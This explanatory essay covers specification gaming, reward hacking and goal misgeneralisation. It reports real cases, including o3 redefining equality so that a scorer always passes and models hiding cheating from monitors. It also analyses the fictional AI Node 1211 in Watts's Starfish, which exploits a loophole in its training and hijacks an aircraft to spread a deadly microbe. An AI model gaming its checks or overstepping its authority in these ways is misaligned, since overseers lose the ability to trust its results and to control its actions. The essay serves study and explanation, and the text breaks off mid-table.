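# Specification gaming and over-literal optimisation, with the case of a fictional disaster-management AI that preferred simplicity

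## What specification gaming is

Specification gaming is usually defined as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". The definition comes from *Specification gaming*, a 2020 article by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind. Their example is a student who is rewarded for correct homework answers and gets the reward by copying from a classmate, without learning anything. Fiction has long used the pattern. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and his food turned to gold too. In Peter Watts's novel *Starfish* (1999), people put Node 1211, a machine that has learned to prefer simple systems to complex ones, in charge of handling a threat to all life.

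An objective is the stated goal, score or reward used to select or judge a system's behaviour. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designers want, as the homework mark stands in for learning. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) lists some proxies that developers of current AI models rely on: user ratings for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence, and unit tests (small automatic checks on a piece of code) for code that works. These are reasonable choices. Nobody can write "helpful" as a formula, and a rating tracks it fairly well over the range of behaviour that designers have in mind.

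*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) illustrates the gap with a robot that has to move a mug. The ideal specification is everything the designer wants, which is for the robot to move the mug within a certain time without breaking anything. The design specification is what the designer writes down, perhaps a formula that rewards keeping away from other objects and penalises slowness. The revealed specification is what the robot actually does. Specification gaming exploits the difference between the ideal and design specifications.

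Krakovna and colleagues count the training environment, as well as the scoring formula, as part of the specification. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes cases where the score is flawed from cases where the score is reasonable but the environment has a bug or an unstated rule. Designers fix the first problem by changing what they reward and the second by fixing the environment, though the boundary is fuzzy because the score and environment together define the task.

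Whether a surprising solution counts as gaming depends on what the designer intended. Krakovna and colleagues compare two unexpected ways to score well. A robot arm flipped a block over instead of stacking it, and the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37, which startled expert players and helped it win the game. The researchers place such solutions on a spectrum and concede that they have no objective way to tell the desirable ones from the undesirable.

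### Reinforcement learning

Much of the technical work on the subject concerns reinforcement learning. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as learning by trial and error how to maximise a numerical reward. The learner is called the agent, and everything outside it is the environment. At each step the agent receives some description of the environment's state and selects an action; one step later it receives a reward and a new state. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions in each state. If low reward follows an action, training can change the policy so that the agent chooses a different action in that state next time. The designer provides the reward but, as the textbook's *Introduction* stresses, nobody shows the agent the correct action, so the agent has to find out for itself how to get reward. In supervised learning, by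 contrast, a person supplies labelled examples.

The agent maximises the total reward over time, called the return. In an episode, which is a single attempt with a definite end, the return can be a plain sum of the rewards. For tasks without an end, designers usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the return is R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ and so on.

Sutton and Barto's chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of an office robot that collects empty drink cans. Its battery is either high or low. The robot can search for cans, wait for somebody to bring one, or, when the battery is low, drive home to recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the battery runs flat, the reward is −3, and somebody has to rescue the robot and recharge it. With these rewards, the robot can earn more overall by going home before the battery runs flat.

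If the −3 is replaced with zero, searching on a low battery always beats going home. A rescue leaves the robot with a full battery, just as a trip home does, and a robot that keeps searching may find another can before it stops. Under the best policy, the robot therefore leaves recharging to the office staff. The learning has worked perfectly, but the designer left the staff's time out of the reward despite caring about it.

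The same chapter warns against rewarding the steps that usually lead to a goal. A chess program that earns reward for capturing pieces might find a way to capture them even if it loses the game.

Some well-known cases of gaming came from evolutionary methods, which run many fixed policies, keep those with the highest scores, vary them at random and repeat. No individual policy learns during its run, but because policies are selected by score, an error in the score has much the same effect as it would on a policy that learns.

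When reinforcement learning is used to train a language model, the model is the agent and the environment is whatever evaluates its answer, as *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) explains. An episode typically consists of one prompt and one answer. The evaluator is often a reward model, a second model that developers train on human judgements to score the first model's outputs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes using a learned reward model instead of a fixed reward function as a main departure from the textbook setting. The reward model approximates human judgements, which themselves approximate quality, so training relies on two proxies in a row. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a simple failure in which the reward model associates length with quality and the language model learns to write long explanations.

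For mathematics and code, developers can replace the reward model with an automatic checker, such as a set of unit tests. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) calls such rewards "reliable and not directly manipulable by the policy", which is true when the model cannot reach the checker but false of some checkers in use. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, describes a case in which OpenAI's model o3 redefined the equality operation so that the scoring program's comparison of its answer with the right one always succeeded.

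### Optimisation pressure

Optimisation pressure is how hard and how widely a system searches for higher scores on its objective. A flawed proxy can be harmless when the search is weak. For example, a student who would do the homework for a small prize may try to find out who has the answers if the prize is large. Krakovna and colleagues point out that when a specification is slightly wrong, a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution, far from the intended one, that a poorer algorithm would miss.

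Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, define optimisation pressure as a number. In one of their two versions, the agent picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q/α), where Q is the best return it can expect after that action, and a larger α makes the choice more random. Pressure is λ = e^(−α), which is near 0 when the agent chooses almost at random and near 1 when it almost always takes the action that scores best. Suppose there are two actions, with Q equal to 1 and 0. At α = 5, the pressure is about 0.007 and the agent picks the better action 55% of the time. At α = 1, the pressure is 0.37 and it picks the better action 73% of the time. At α = 0.1, the pressure is 0.90 and it picks the better action practically every time.

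They used this scale to test Goodhart's law, often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Applied to rewards, the law predicts that optimising a proxy harder first improves performance on the true objective and then, past some point, makes it worse. Karwowski and colleagues looked for this pattern using randomly drawn pairs of true and proxy rewards in several families of small artificial environments. They found it in 19.3% of their experiments and call it common but not universal. The percentage depends on how they drew the rewards, so it is weak evidence of how often real systems go wrong. The result is still evidence against the idea that maximising any imperfect proxy must end badly.

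### Wrong objective, wrong goal, or plain failure

The can-collecting robot without its penalty has a wrong objective and satisfies it. A system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct objective, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know in advance. It earns positive reward for a correct visit and negative reward for an incorrect one. During training, an "expert" bot visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then swapped in an "anti-expert" that took a wrong order. The agent followed this bot too, steering skilfully around obstacles while its total reward became more and more negative, even though it could observe its past reward. The agent had never received positive reward for a wrong order,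 but in training, following the other bot had produced the same behaviour as visiting the spheres in the right order.

The same agent also showed ordinary incompetence. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. This was a failure to generalise, but not a failure of goals. A failure of goals is worse, because an agent that stands still scores about zero, while one that competently follows a bad guide scores much lower.

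Shah and colleagues classify a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if the system could do the intended task in the new setting, perhaps after a little tuning, and its behaviour there fits some other goal instead. "Goal" here describes behaviour, and the system need not represent a goal internally or desire anything.

Real episodes can be hard to assign to a single category. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that *goal misspecification*, the choice of a wrong objective, can occur together with goal misgeneralisation in one system. Lack of skill can also look like gaming. METR gave models a programming task that permitted only a few operations. Many runs used forbidden ones and scored very well because the scoring program was poor at detecting them. METR could not tell whether the models had learned a strategy for raising scores or had lost track of the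 instruction, and it left the task out of one of its counts. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) records the same doubt about other language-model examples.

An agent can learn the wrong goal, such as following a bot when the reward was for something else. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) expect such goals to be easier to learn than the intended ones, in part because they may depend on simpler features of the environment. This tendency of learning systems is different from Occam's razor, the much older rule of preferring the simplest of several hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well. Formal versions of the rule compare the hypotheses' description length, the number of bits needed to state each one. The rule ranks hypotheses about the world and gives no reason to want the world itself to be simpler.

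### Reward hacking

Reward hacking is specification gaming by a system that is trained on a reward, or that pursues a reward or test score. The can-collecting robot that never drives home is an example, whereas the copying student only games a specification. Researchers call it reward tampering when an agent interferes with the machinery that produces the reward, for example by altering a sensor or the memory that stores the score. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) treats reward tampering as a special case of reward hacking.

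Authors use these terms differently. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, treat specification gaming and reward hacking as rough equivalents. They count an action as gaming if developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on an evaluation function. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) first equates the terms, then lists specification gaming as one of six categories of reward hacking. Rogero's broader usage includes image classifiers that were supposed to detect pneumonia but learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from. If the diagnoses in their training data were correct, that case is closer to goal misgeneralisation.

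Skalse and colleagues offered the first formal definition of reward hacking. They call a proxy and a true reward "hackable" if the two rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. This is a property of the two reward functions and the available policies, so it can hold before any agent has trained on either reward. Laidlaw (2025), in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, defines the term relative to a reference distribution of behaviour. Outside that distribution, pursuing the proxy makes the system worse at the true objective.

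The disagreement that matters most in practice concerns the difference between training and use. A post on the forum LessWrong, *confusion around the term reward hacking*, distinguishes exploiting a flawed training reward from "task gaming", in which a model cheats on a task set in a prompt. The two often occur together, but a model can learn to flatter users because flattery scores well in training, without cheating on any stated task. It can also learn to cheat from documents that discuss cheating, without any flawed reward. METR notes that the models it tests receive no reward for their scores, and takes their cheating as a sign of what earlier training reinforced. That inference is plausible, but the forum post lists other possible causes, and if one of them is responsible, fixing the training reward will not be enough.

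"Gaming" also suggests cunning, which the definition does not require. METR observes that older game-playing agents lacked the general knowledge to work out what their designers intended. However, when METR asked o3 whether one of its exploits fitted the user's intention, o3 answered no ten times out of ten. In late 2025 NIST, the US standards agency, set aside the question of awareness for its own purposes. It counts a solution as cheating on a test if the solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood or should have understood.

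### Kinds of evidence

A novel can give a vivid, coherent account of a capable system sacrificing human welfare because its objective leaves welfare out, but the author chooses the ending, so the story can't show whether a real system could do this. Formal analysis establishes what follows from stated assumptions. Skalse and colleagues ask only whether there are two policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite order. They acknowledge that this standard is conservative, because ordinary training might never produce the policy that the proxy wrongly prefers.

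Collected cases show that specification gaming happens. Krakovna and colleagues had gathered about 60 by 2020, including a boat-racing agent that circled for points and never finished the course. A collection cannot show how often gaming happens, because people tend to report what surprised them and nobody counts the runs in which the reward worked as intended. Researchers can measure a rate in experiments with learning agents, where they change the reward or the surroundings and hold the rest fixed, but these experiments take place in small simulated worlds where only a score is at stake.

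Tests of language models examine systems that people use, but the results vary widely by task. METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of an early o3's runs on one collection of tasks, and in every run on one task from another collection. Cheating on a programming test also doesn't show directly what a model would do when human lives are at stake. Records of emergency and health decisions do involve human lives, but they also involve budgets, laws and staff shortages, which make it harder to attribute a bad outcome to the proxy. In these records, people and institutions, rather than AI systems, often do the optimising.

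METR warns that if developers penalise a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, they also favour whatever cheating the monitor misses. A fall in detected gaming after such training could therefore mean either that the remedy worked or that the model became better at hiding its cheating.

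## The disaster-management AI in Peter Watts's Starfish

*Starfish* (Watts, 1999) is set around Beebe Station, a geothermal power plant on the Pacific floor, on the Juan de Fuca Rift west of Seattle. The Grid Authority runs the station and staffs it with surgically altered divers called rifters. Late in the book, the authorities find that a microbe called βehemoth lives in the hot vents nearby. It is the survivor of a second kind of early life that lost out to the ancestors of everything else billions of years ago. Its leaky cells absorb nutrients very fast, but in cold salt water they burn so much energy keeping their salts in balance that the microbe dies before it can reach another vent. A human body is warm and much less salty than the sea, so a diver could carry βehemoth ashore. There it could eventually starve the rest of the biosphere by taking the nutrients that other life depends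 on.

Patricia Rowan, an executive who helps run the response, explains this to Yves Scanlon, a company psychologist who visited the station and is now in quarantine. She tells him that most antibiotics do not work on the microbe and the others kill the patient. An organism engineered to fight it would either die out too soon or spread too slowly. That leaves containment, which means destroying the places where βehemoth lives and killing anyone who may be carrying it. When Scanlon asks who makes those decisions, Rowan corrects "who" to "what", because an AI makes them.

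### How Node 1211 got the job

The first sterilisations were local and went well. Then the projections got worse, and the governments and corporations involved began to quarrel. Mexico stood to lose its whole western coast and could not do the work itself, but would not let its northern neighbour do it. Other members of the consortium distrusted Japan, or one another, and some had moral qualms. The consortium wanted a decision-maker with no stake in the outcome and no remorse, so it chose a smart gel, a computer grown from cultured nerve tissue. Gels learn by reinforcement and form their own connections, so nobody can inspect how one reaches a decision.

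To rule out rigging, the consortium drew a gel at random from the computer network, and every member helped train it. They then authorised it to act alone. It first had a second gel installed on the rift to run simulations, which Rowan and her colleagues took as a good sign.

The gel they drew was Node 1211. Watts tells part of the story from its point of view, revealing what the consortium does not know. 1211 used to disinfect the network. Like every gel there, it had learned to pass files, which were simple and stayed much the same, and to destroy the complex programs that copied themselves and attacked the files. From this work it derived a general rule that simpler systems are better than complex ones. Watts gives the rule a lower limit, below which a thing is too simple to count as a system. Without that limit, 1211 might have favoured bare rock over either form of life.

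After a gap of unknown length, 1211 receives new data. One set describes the biosphere, with labels such as nitrogen fixation and biodiversity. Another describes βehemoth, and a third lists the signals 1211 can send. 1211 does not know what the labels mean, or whether they mean anything. It works out that the right signal depends on comparing the two systems. It simulates them together and finds that they can't coexist, so it has to choose between them. The biosphere contains trillions of redundant parts, including human beings, whom the comparison never singles out. βehemoth is simpler and wins about 71% of the simulated contests.

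However, the consortium has trained 1211 to destroy βehemoth's habitat, and 1211 cannot unlearn this. It considers leaving the vents alone but rejects the idea. Instead it looks for a way to move some of the microbe to a new home before the old one is destroyed.

### Chess or checkers

Scanlon objects that gels are black boxes. Rowan replies that gels can talk, so anybody who wants to know how one thinks can ask it. Scanlon suspects that a gel has only learned which sounds to make in response to which other sounds. She points out that people also learn to talk by trial and error, and that the gel has done its job so far. Scanlon asks to speak to it.

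When Scanlon questions it, the gel at first denies having feelings or preferences and says only that it tends to repeat behaviour that has been reinforced. It answers in scraps of other people's speech, drawling one reply and sounding like Rowan in the next. Scanlon then proposes that, for the rest of the conversation, reinforced behaviour will "feel good" and behaviour that dies out will "feel bad". On those terms, the gel's present work feels good, as did its old work on the network. Orders feel good if they promote something that is already reinforced.

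Scanlon then asks how it would feel about playing chess, if the game didn't interfere with its other tasks. The gel has never played, so it looks chess up and answers "good". It gives the same answer about checkers, on the same condition. When Scanlon asks which would be better, it picks checkers without hesitating. He thanks it and ends the conversation.

The question works because most other things are equal. Neither game interferes with the gel's duties, and it has no past rewards from chess to influence the answer. The gel rates the games the same when asked about each separately, and shows a preference only when it has to rank them. An obvious difference is that checkers is simpler. Outside a novel, one such answer would be weak evidence. Checkers was also the second game Scanlon named, so a machine that repeats the last option it hears would have given the same reply. A careful tester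 would reverse the order and try other pairs. Watts resolves the doubt by switching to 1211's point of view, from which choosing between chess and checkers is the same problem as choosing between the biosphere and βehemoth.

Scanlon understands the answer and tells nobody. He has no children or living relatives, and he does not care about any life beyond his own. His silence may also save the crew at Beebe, at least for a while. But after ten years of faithful service to the Grid Authority, he has become its prisoner, and he relishes the power of knowing that a word from him could save the world.

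### The second gel and the casualty ceiling

On the seabed, the rifters have found the second gel. Life at the vent has given them a faint telepathic sense, so they can tell how hard the gel is thinking but not what about. One of them, Mike Brander, plots their impressions and finds a cycle of about fifteen minutes in which the activity climbs in steps. The steps fall almost exactly where they would if the gel were simulating a tremor travelling east from the vent and crossing one fault after another. The last and largest step corresponds to the Cascadia Subduction Zone, a fault off the coast where strain has been building for five hundred years.

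Ken Lubin, another rifter, works out that the gel, which controls a nuclear bomb, is repeatedly predicting what would happen on the mainland if the bomb went off now. When the predicted earthquake is too destructive, the gel abandons the run and starts again. It will detonate the bomb once the predicted damage falls below some threshold. Rowan's later thoughts support his explanation. The planners had expected to wait a week or a month for the right moment, and their modellers gave even odds of doing the job without breaking a window.

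The second gel's objective therefore includes a proxy for human welfare, the size of the earthquake on the coast. This proxy is reasonable for people who live ashore, but it gives no weight to the crew, who live beside the bomb. The planners left the crew out deliberately because they have decided to sacrifice them.

The planners also count people in their own models. Rowan tells Scanlon that releasing him would almost certainly do no harm, and that the chance of regretting it is perhaps one in a thousand, or one in ten thousand. They keep him locked up because, with eight billion people at stake, a risk of one in ten thousand amounts to 800,000 expected deaths, without counting the rest of the biosphere. Scanlon asks whether the models include a death toll at which the planners would admit defeat. They do, at two and a half billion, which would mean burning the whole Pacific Rim.

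Rowan describes this ceiling as the point beyond which, according to the models, further killing would be futile, so it is a practical limit rather than a moral one. Up to that point, the planners will accept deaths in exchange for enough safety. They at least count those deaths in their calculations, whereas 1211 does not.

### What the machine does, and what people do about it

A caller the crew do not recognise tells them to wait inside the station for evacuation in twelve hours. Nobody answers when they call back. Meanwhile, a scheduling program hires a submarine pilot, Joel Kita, at eight and a half times the basic rate. Three of the rifters leave to swim for the mainland, and only Lenie Clarke, the main character, goes aboard. A gel pilots the aircraft that carries the submarine, and it tells Kita that it will drop Clarke in the sea fifteen kilometres from shore. Kita traces the instruction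 to another gel on the network. Neither he nor Clarke can make sense of it, but the reader can tell that 1211 is moving βehemoth to its new home through Clarke, who is a carrier.

By then Rowan has gone over Scanlon's interview repeatedly in her head. She takes the recording to the technical staff, who are puzzled at first and then panic. By the time they understand, satellite cameras show a shuttle over the rift that is officially docked at Astoria. The planners can no longer wait for a safe moment. They use an ordinary programmable computer to send the detonation code, so that the second gel cannot influence the decision, and nobody warns the coast. The blast sets off a magnitude 9.5 earthquake in Cascadia, which strikes a region of ten million people, and a thirty-metre wave kills five million refugees on the shore. A missile brings down the aircraft. Clarke survives and starts swimming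 for land.

The deaths on the coast thus follow from a human decision, although 1211 forced it. Elias Murphy, a gel specialist, makes this point to Rowan in the sequel, *Maelstrom* (2001), which opens with the two of them discussing the cause. Rowan says that the engineers had taught gels to protect data, and that the gels had somehow generalised this into a preference for simple systems. The hijacked aircraft was two hours away from releasing its carriers.

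Murphy is not worried about the ideas about βehemoth that 1211 has passed to other gels, because those gels have no authority to act on them and the ideas should die out in a week or two without fresh reinforcement. He compares gels to autopilots, which can land a plane with no notion of what a plane is. His forecast assumes that all the carriers are dead. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *Maelstrom*, an investigator finds that βehemoth is spreading along Clarke's route and that the network influences the movements of both. *βehemoth* (Watts, 2004) resumes the story five years after Clarke came ashore, with much of North America in ruins. By then she must have a dozen times as many victims as Rowan.

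### What kind of failure it is

Nobody in the novel orders 1211 to apply Occam's razor or scores it for simplicity, and the technical staff protest to Rowan that they never taught it to prefer simple systems. The feedback in its first job was correct, because the operators did want it to keep files and destroy infections. But keeping the files and keeping the simpler system called for the same action, so the feedback could not distinguish between the two goals, and 1211 learned to keep the simpler system. In its new job the two goals called for different actions, because the simpler system was the infection.

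This is goal misgeneralisation, as with the agent that followed a bad guide. Like that agent, 1211 seems capable of the intended task, since it has detailed data on both systems, simulates how they interact and plans well enough to divert an aircraft. If it had been bad at its job, the consortium would have noticed and stopped using it for that job.

The fit is not perfect, because the consortium trained 1211 a second time, and that training evidently reinforced the destruction of βehemoth's habitat. If the retraining never reinforced keeping the rest of life alive, the new objective was incomplete and is partly to blame.

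1211's escape plan also has an element of specification gaming. Taken literally, its conditioning requires it to wreck the vents. It plans to do so after shipping out some of the microbe βehemoth, which would satisfy the letter of the training but defeat its purpose of getting rid of the microbe. Unlike the can-collecting robot, which collected more reward by never driving home, 1211 gains no reinforcement from the evacuation. It exploits the loophole to serve a preference from its old job.

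The gel's central choice would be specification gaming only if somebody had set an objective that a victory for βehemoth satisfies. Suppose the consortium, anxious to be neutral, had told the gel to protect whichever system was more likely to prevail, and had assumed this meant the biosphere. Since βehemoth won 71% of the simulations, a gel that sided with the microbe would be following its instructions exactly. An order to leave the least complex living system in place would have the same result.

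The two failures need different repairs. The consortium can fix a faulty written objective by rewriting it. That would not fix 1211 as Watts describes it, because its preference for simplicity was never in its instructions. Its trainers would have needed examples in which simple things were harmful or complex things harmless, such as a very short virus or a large, intricate file that the gel should let through.

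### The human errors

1211's preference would have done little damage if people had not also made several mistakes. Most of these mistakes stem from the fact that nobody at the Grid Authority understands how the gels evaluate information, as the Kirkus review of Watts's novel notes.

The consortium chose its gel at random, a sensible precaution against a member tampering with a candidate beforehand. But this gave no protection against a bias shared by every candidate, and all the gels on the network had learned the same filtering work.

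Nobody tested what the gel preferred, either. The members watched its performance and had no complaints. But a gel whose goal was to eliminate βehemoth and a gel that had only learned to destroy vents would have behaved the same way up to that point, so good performance could not show which one they had. Murphy later says that simple interrogation will identify the affected gels, now that the engineers know what to look for. That condition is important, because Scanlon's test took only a few minutes but depended on his thinking to compare a simple game with a complicated one. Rowan reflects that, until the disaster, it had not occurred to anyone that gels might have biases of their own.

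Rowan also mistook fluent answers for understanding. From its own point of view, 1211 spends most of the conversation matching incoming signals to learned replies until the signals stop. It plans to find out some day, when it is less busy, whether these exchanges mean anything. But its answer about checkers was true, and nothing in the interview suggests that it was hiding its preference for simplicity. Rowan heard the answer when Scanlon did but didn't see what it meant until too late. Talking to the gel was a good idea, and it could have given her a much earlier warning if somebody had asked a better question and thought about the reply.

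The consortium also let 1211 act alone, because any human supervisor would have belonged to one of the quarrelling parties. Murphy explains that other gels were no danger because they controlled nothing that mattered. The consortium could still fire the bomb without the gel's consent, but it apparently could not recall the aircraft, only shoot it down.

The consortium was capable of more caution than it showed with 1211. In Watts's third novel, officials who can kill millions with a single command have artificial neurotransmitters in their brains, and any attempt to misuse their power causes a violent seizure. The consortium asked for no comparable safeguard on 1211, seemingly because it assumed that a machine without human motives would be impartial.

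Secrecy made this worse. The technical staff complain that Rowan never told them what was at stake, or even really what they were doing, so the people best placed to devise a test of the gel's preferences did not know that they needed one.

### Langford's objection

The critic David Langford liked much of the book but didn't find the gels entirely convincing. He writes in Ansible's review of *Starfish* that their hidden flaw seems to belong to "another and Asimovian decade of sf". Isaac Asimov's robot stories centre on built-in laws, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being. Langford has in mind the familiar plot in which the makers discover too late that they never defined "injure".

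He has a point about the form. A single hidden rule that explains everything and can be exposed by one clever question is a device from puzzle stories. A real learning system might just as easily develop a mix of tendencies that are only partly consistent, in which case a question about board games would reveal very little.

The cause, however, differs from that in the Asimov plot, where somebody writes a law that contains a loose word and a tighter definition would have prevented the trouble. 1211's operators rewarded the right behaviour, but the gel still learned a preference that they did not intend. They could not have defined the rule more carefully, because they did not know that there was one. Agents in laboratory simulations have since gone wrong in the same way. This is the best reply to Langford and answers the charge of a definitional slip, but it does not make the plot any more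 likely. He also finds the large-scale disasters less believable than the life of the station. That criticism is stronger, since a great deal has to go wrong at once.

### The story as evidence

Watts told ActuSF in a 2012 interview that he treats storytelling as a kind of thought experiment, starting from a premise and asking what the consequences are. By that standard the 1211 plot holds together. The simpler option is also the harmless one in the gel's first job, but not in its second. The gel remains competent and has the power to act, and nobody sees in time whether it has learned to protect simplicity or harmlessness. The plot depends on all of these conditions, so a reader who worries about a real system can ask which of them that system meets.

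1211 also acts without malice or a will to survive. In the same interview Watts rejects the *Terminator* scenario, in which the military computer Skynet attacks people to preserve itself. He argues that intelligence does not have to come with an agenda, and that a machine without the brain structures behind fear would not fear for its life. 1211 fits this view, since it puts nearly all life on Earth at risk in the course of sorting one kind of data from another.

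The novel cannot show how likely any of this is. Watts made up the figure of 71% (given to six decimal places in the text), the even odds for the coast and the ceiling of two and a half billion. In his notes to the book, he traces the gels to Masuo Aizawa, a researcher in Tokyo who by 1992 had connected a few neurons into precursors of simple logic gates. Watts invented everything between that work and Node 1211, and he admits in the notes that he twisted some of the novel's facts on purpose.

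Watts told ActuSF that in his first draft, Clarke crawled onto the Pacific shore and died there. The publisher thought American readers would not accept such a bleak ending, so she survives in the published book, which sold well enough for a sequel. In the sequels, the microbe she carries devastates a continent.

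## Simplicity as a rule for beliefs and as a rule for choices

Occam's razor is a rule for choosing between explanations, while Node 1211's similar-sounding preference for simple systems is about what the world should be like. The razor can still do harm indirectly, when a machine relies on it to work out what people want.

### Measuring simplicity

Counting words is a poor way to measure simplicity. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Occam's Razor* cites the novelist Robert Heinlein's joke that the simplest explanation of anything is that the lady down the street is a witch and she did it. The sentence is short only because the listener already knows what a witch is. Similarly, an angry Thor seems a simpler explanation of lightning than Maxwell's equations because people have a word for anger and brains that produce it. But a programmer, who has to spell everything out, would find the equations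 far easier to simulate than an angry mind.

Theorists measure the simplicity of an object by the length of its shortest description in a fixed language. If the language is a general-purpose programming language, they call this length Kolmogorov complexity. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has a short description, since a one-line program can print it. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has no short description, so a program that prints it must contain roughly the whole list.

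Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, turns description length into probability. It considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives a program of L bits the weight 2^(−L), the chance of producing that program by flipping a coin for each bit. A 10-bit program gets a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit program gets about one in a million. In the notation of *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty* (2025), the probability of a string x is P(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), where the sum runs over all programs p whose output starts with x, and |p| is the length of p. The probability that the next symbol is a is then P(xa)/P(x).

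These weights determine how much extra complexity a better fit can justify. Suppose a coin lands HTTHHT. The hypothesis that somebody fixed the coin to land that way gives the result a probability of 1, while the fair-coin hypothesis gives it 1/64. But the first hypothesis has to list six outcomes, which takes six bits and divides its weight by 64, cancelling the advantage of its better fit. Now suppose that twenty flips show one head and a tail, then two heads and a tail, and so on up to five heads and a tail. A fair coin gives this sequence a probability of 2^(−20). If a rule that predicts the sequence exactly takes 12 more bits to state than "the coin is fair", it is favoured by a factor of 2^8, or 256.

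Minimum message length is closely related to Solomonoff induction. The sender first transmits a description of a code and then the data in that code, and the best explanation is the one that makes the whole message shortest. Witchcraft is a poor explanation for the sequence 0101010101, because the sender still has to send all ten digits and the accusation only makes the message longer. The main difference is that minimum message length picks a single best explanation, while Solomonoff induction adds up the predictions of all of them.

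### What simplicity does for prediction

A short calculation shows how the weights can help. If a predictor loses −log₂ q bits when it gave probability q to what happened, a fifty-fifty guess loses one bit and a confident correct prediction loses almost nothing. Because Solomonoff's mixture includes every hypothesis, the probability it gives to the data is at least 2^(−L) times the probability given by any hypothesis of length L. Taking logarithms shows that the mixture's total loss exceeds that hypothesis's loss by at most L bits, however long the data run. If the true rule takes 40 bits to state, the mixture loses at most 40 bits more in total than a predictor that knew the rule from the start.

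A predictor can't give every hypothesis a large weight, because the weights can add up to no more than 1. A predictor that favours short programs learns quickly if the truth is a short program but may learn slowly if it is a long one. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Marcus Hutter draws the strong conclusion from results of this kind that Solomonoff's method solves the problem of prediction in an unknown environment, provided only that the environment is computable.

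Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, is more sceptical. Success in the long run is guaranteed because every hypothesis has some weight. Many other ways of assigning weights would give the same guarantee, so it is unclear what simplicity adds. The full method also can't be carried out by any computer. For any predictor that a computer can run, an opponent can construct a sequence that defeats it by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. A computer can run the opponent's procedure too, so the predictor fails on a computable sequence.

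Statistical learning theory, the mathematics of when success on past examples carries over to new ones, offers a more practical case for simplicity. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, uses the example of an underwater camera that counts sea bass. People label some of the pictures, and a program looks for a rule that separates bass from everything else by the object's size and the picture's brightness. If the program may choose only among straight lines, and a line classifies a large sample well, that line will probably do about as well on new pictures. If the program may draw any curve, it can fit almost any set of labels, including mistaken ones, so a good fit is little evidence that the curve will do well on new pictures.

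Simplicity here is a property of the set of rules that the program may choose from. The guarantee is also relative to that set, so it covers only getting close to the best straight line, which may still be a poor way to recognise a bass. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023), an earlier paper with the same main title, therefore treats prior knowledge as a check on the push towards simplicity. Sterkenburg's justification is a means-ends argument. It does not depend on the truth being simple or on simplicity being valuable in itself, and it gives no reason to prefer a river with fewer kinds of fish.

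The theory also assumes that new cases come from the same source as the training examples. 1211's second job broke that assumption completely.

### The choice of language

The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of language matters. For any two general-purpose programming languages, the lengths of the shortest descriptions of the same thing differ by at most a constant, roughly the size of a program that translates one language into the other. If the translator takes 1,000 bits, the difference hardly matters for a description of a billion bits.

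The choice of language can matter a great deal for a single short description. The constant has no upper limit, and anyone who chooses the language after seeing the hypotheses can make the description of their favourite as short as they like. More data help, because predictors that start from different languages tend to converge. But Neth's *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that this convergence applies to the ideal method, which nobody can run. The approximations that computers can run do not always converge.

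Agents have a further problem because their actions affect what they observe. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI weights possible environments by description length, then takes the action with the highest expected reward. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) construct a description language that makes AIXI believe it will get ordinary rewards while it follows some fixed policy, and no reward ever again if it departs from it. As long as the policy gives tolerable rewards, AIXI never departs from it and so never discovers that the belief is false.

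*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) restates the problem and notes that extra exploration can ease it. But Leike and Hutter warn that one agent designed to explore enough would have to try actions it knows are probably very harmful or dangerous. Extra exploration is therefore a poor remedy for an agent whose experiments would affect the only biosphere available.

### From hypotheses to outcomes

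An agent that has to choose needs a probability for each outcome and a value for how good that outcome would be. For each action, it multiplies the two for every outcome and adds up the results. In AIXI, Occam's razor helps set the probabilities and has no bearing on the values, which is the proper role for simplicity.

"The coin is fair" is about as short as a hypothesis gets, yet nearly every long run of fair coin flips has no short description. Someone who accepts the hypothesis should therefore expect complicated results and has no reason to be disappointed by them.

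An agent can still learn a preference for simplicity in training, as 1211 did. An example with invented numbers shows how much such training leaves undetermined. In it, a machine first filters files and then has to choose between two worlds.

| Stage | Option | Length | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Harmless file | 20 | 0 |
| Training | Harmful virus | 200 | −10 |
| Deployment | Surviving biosphere | 900 | 100 |
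| Deployment | World of one microbe | 40 | 0 |

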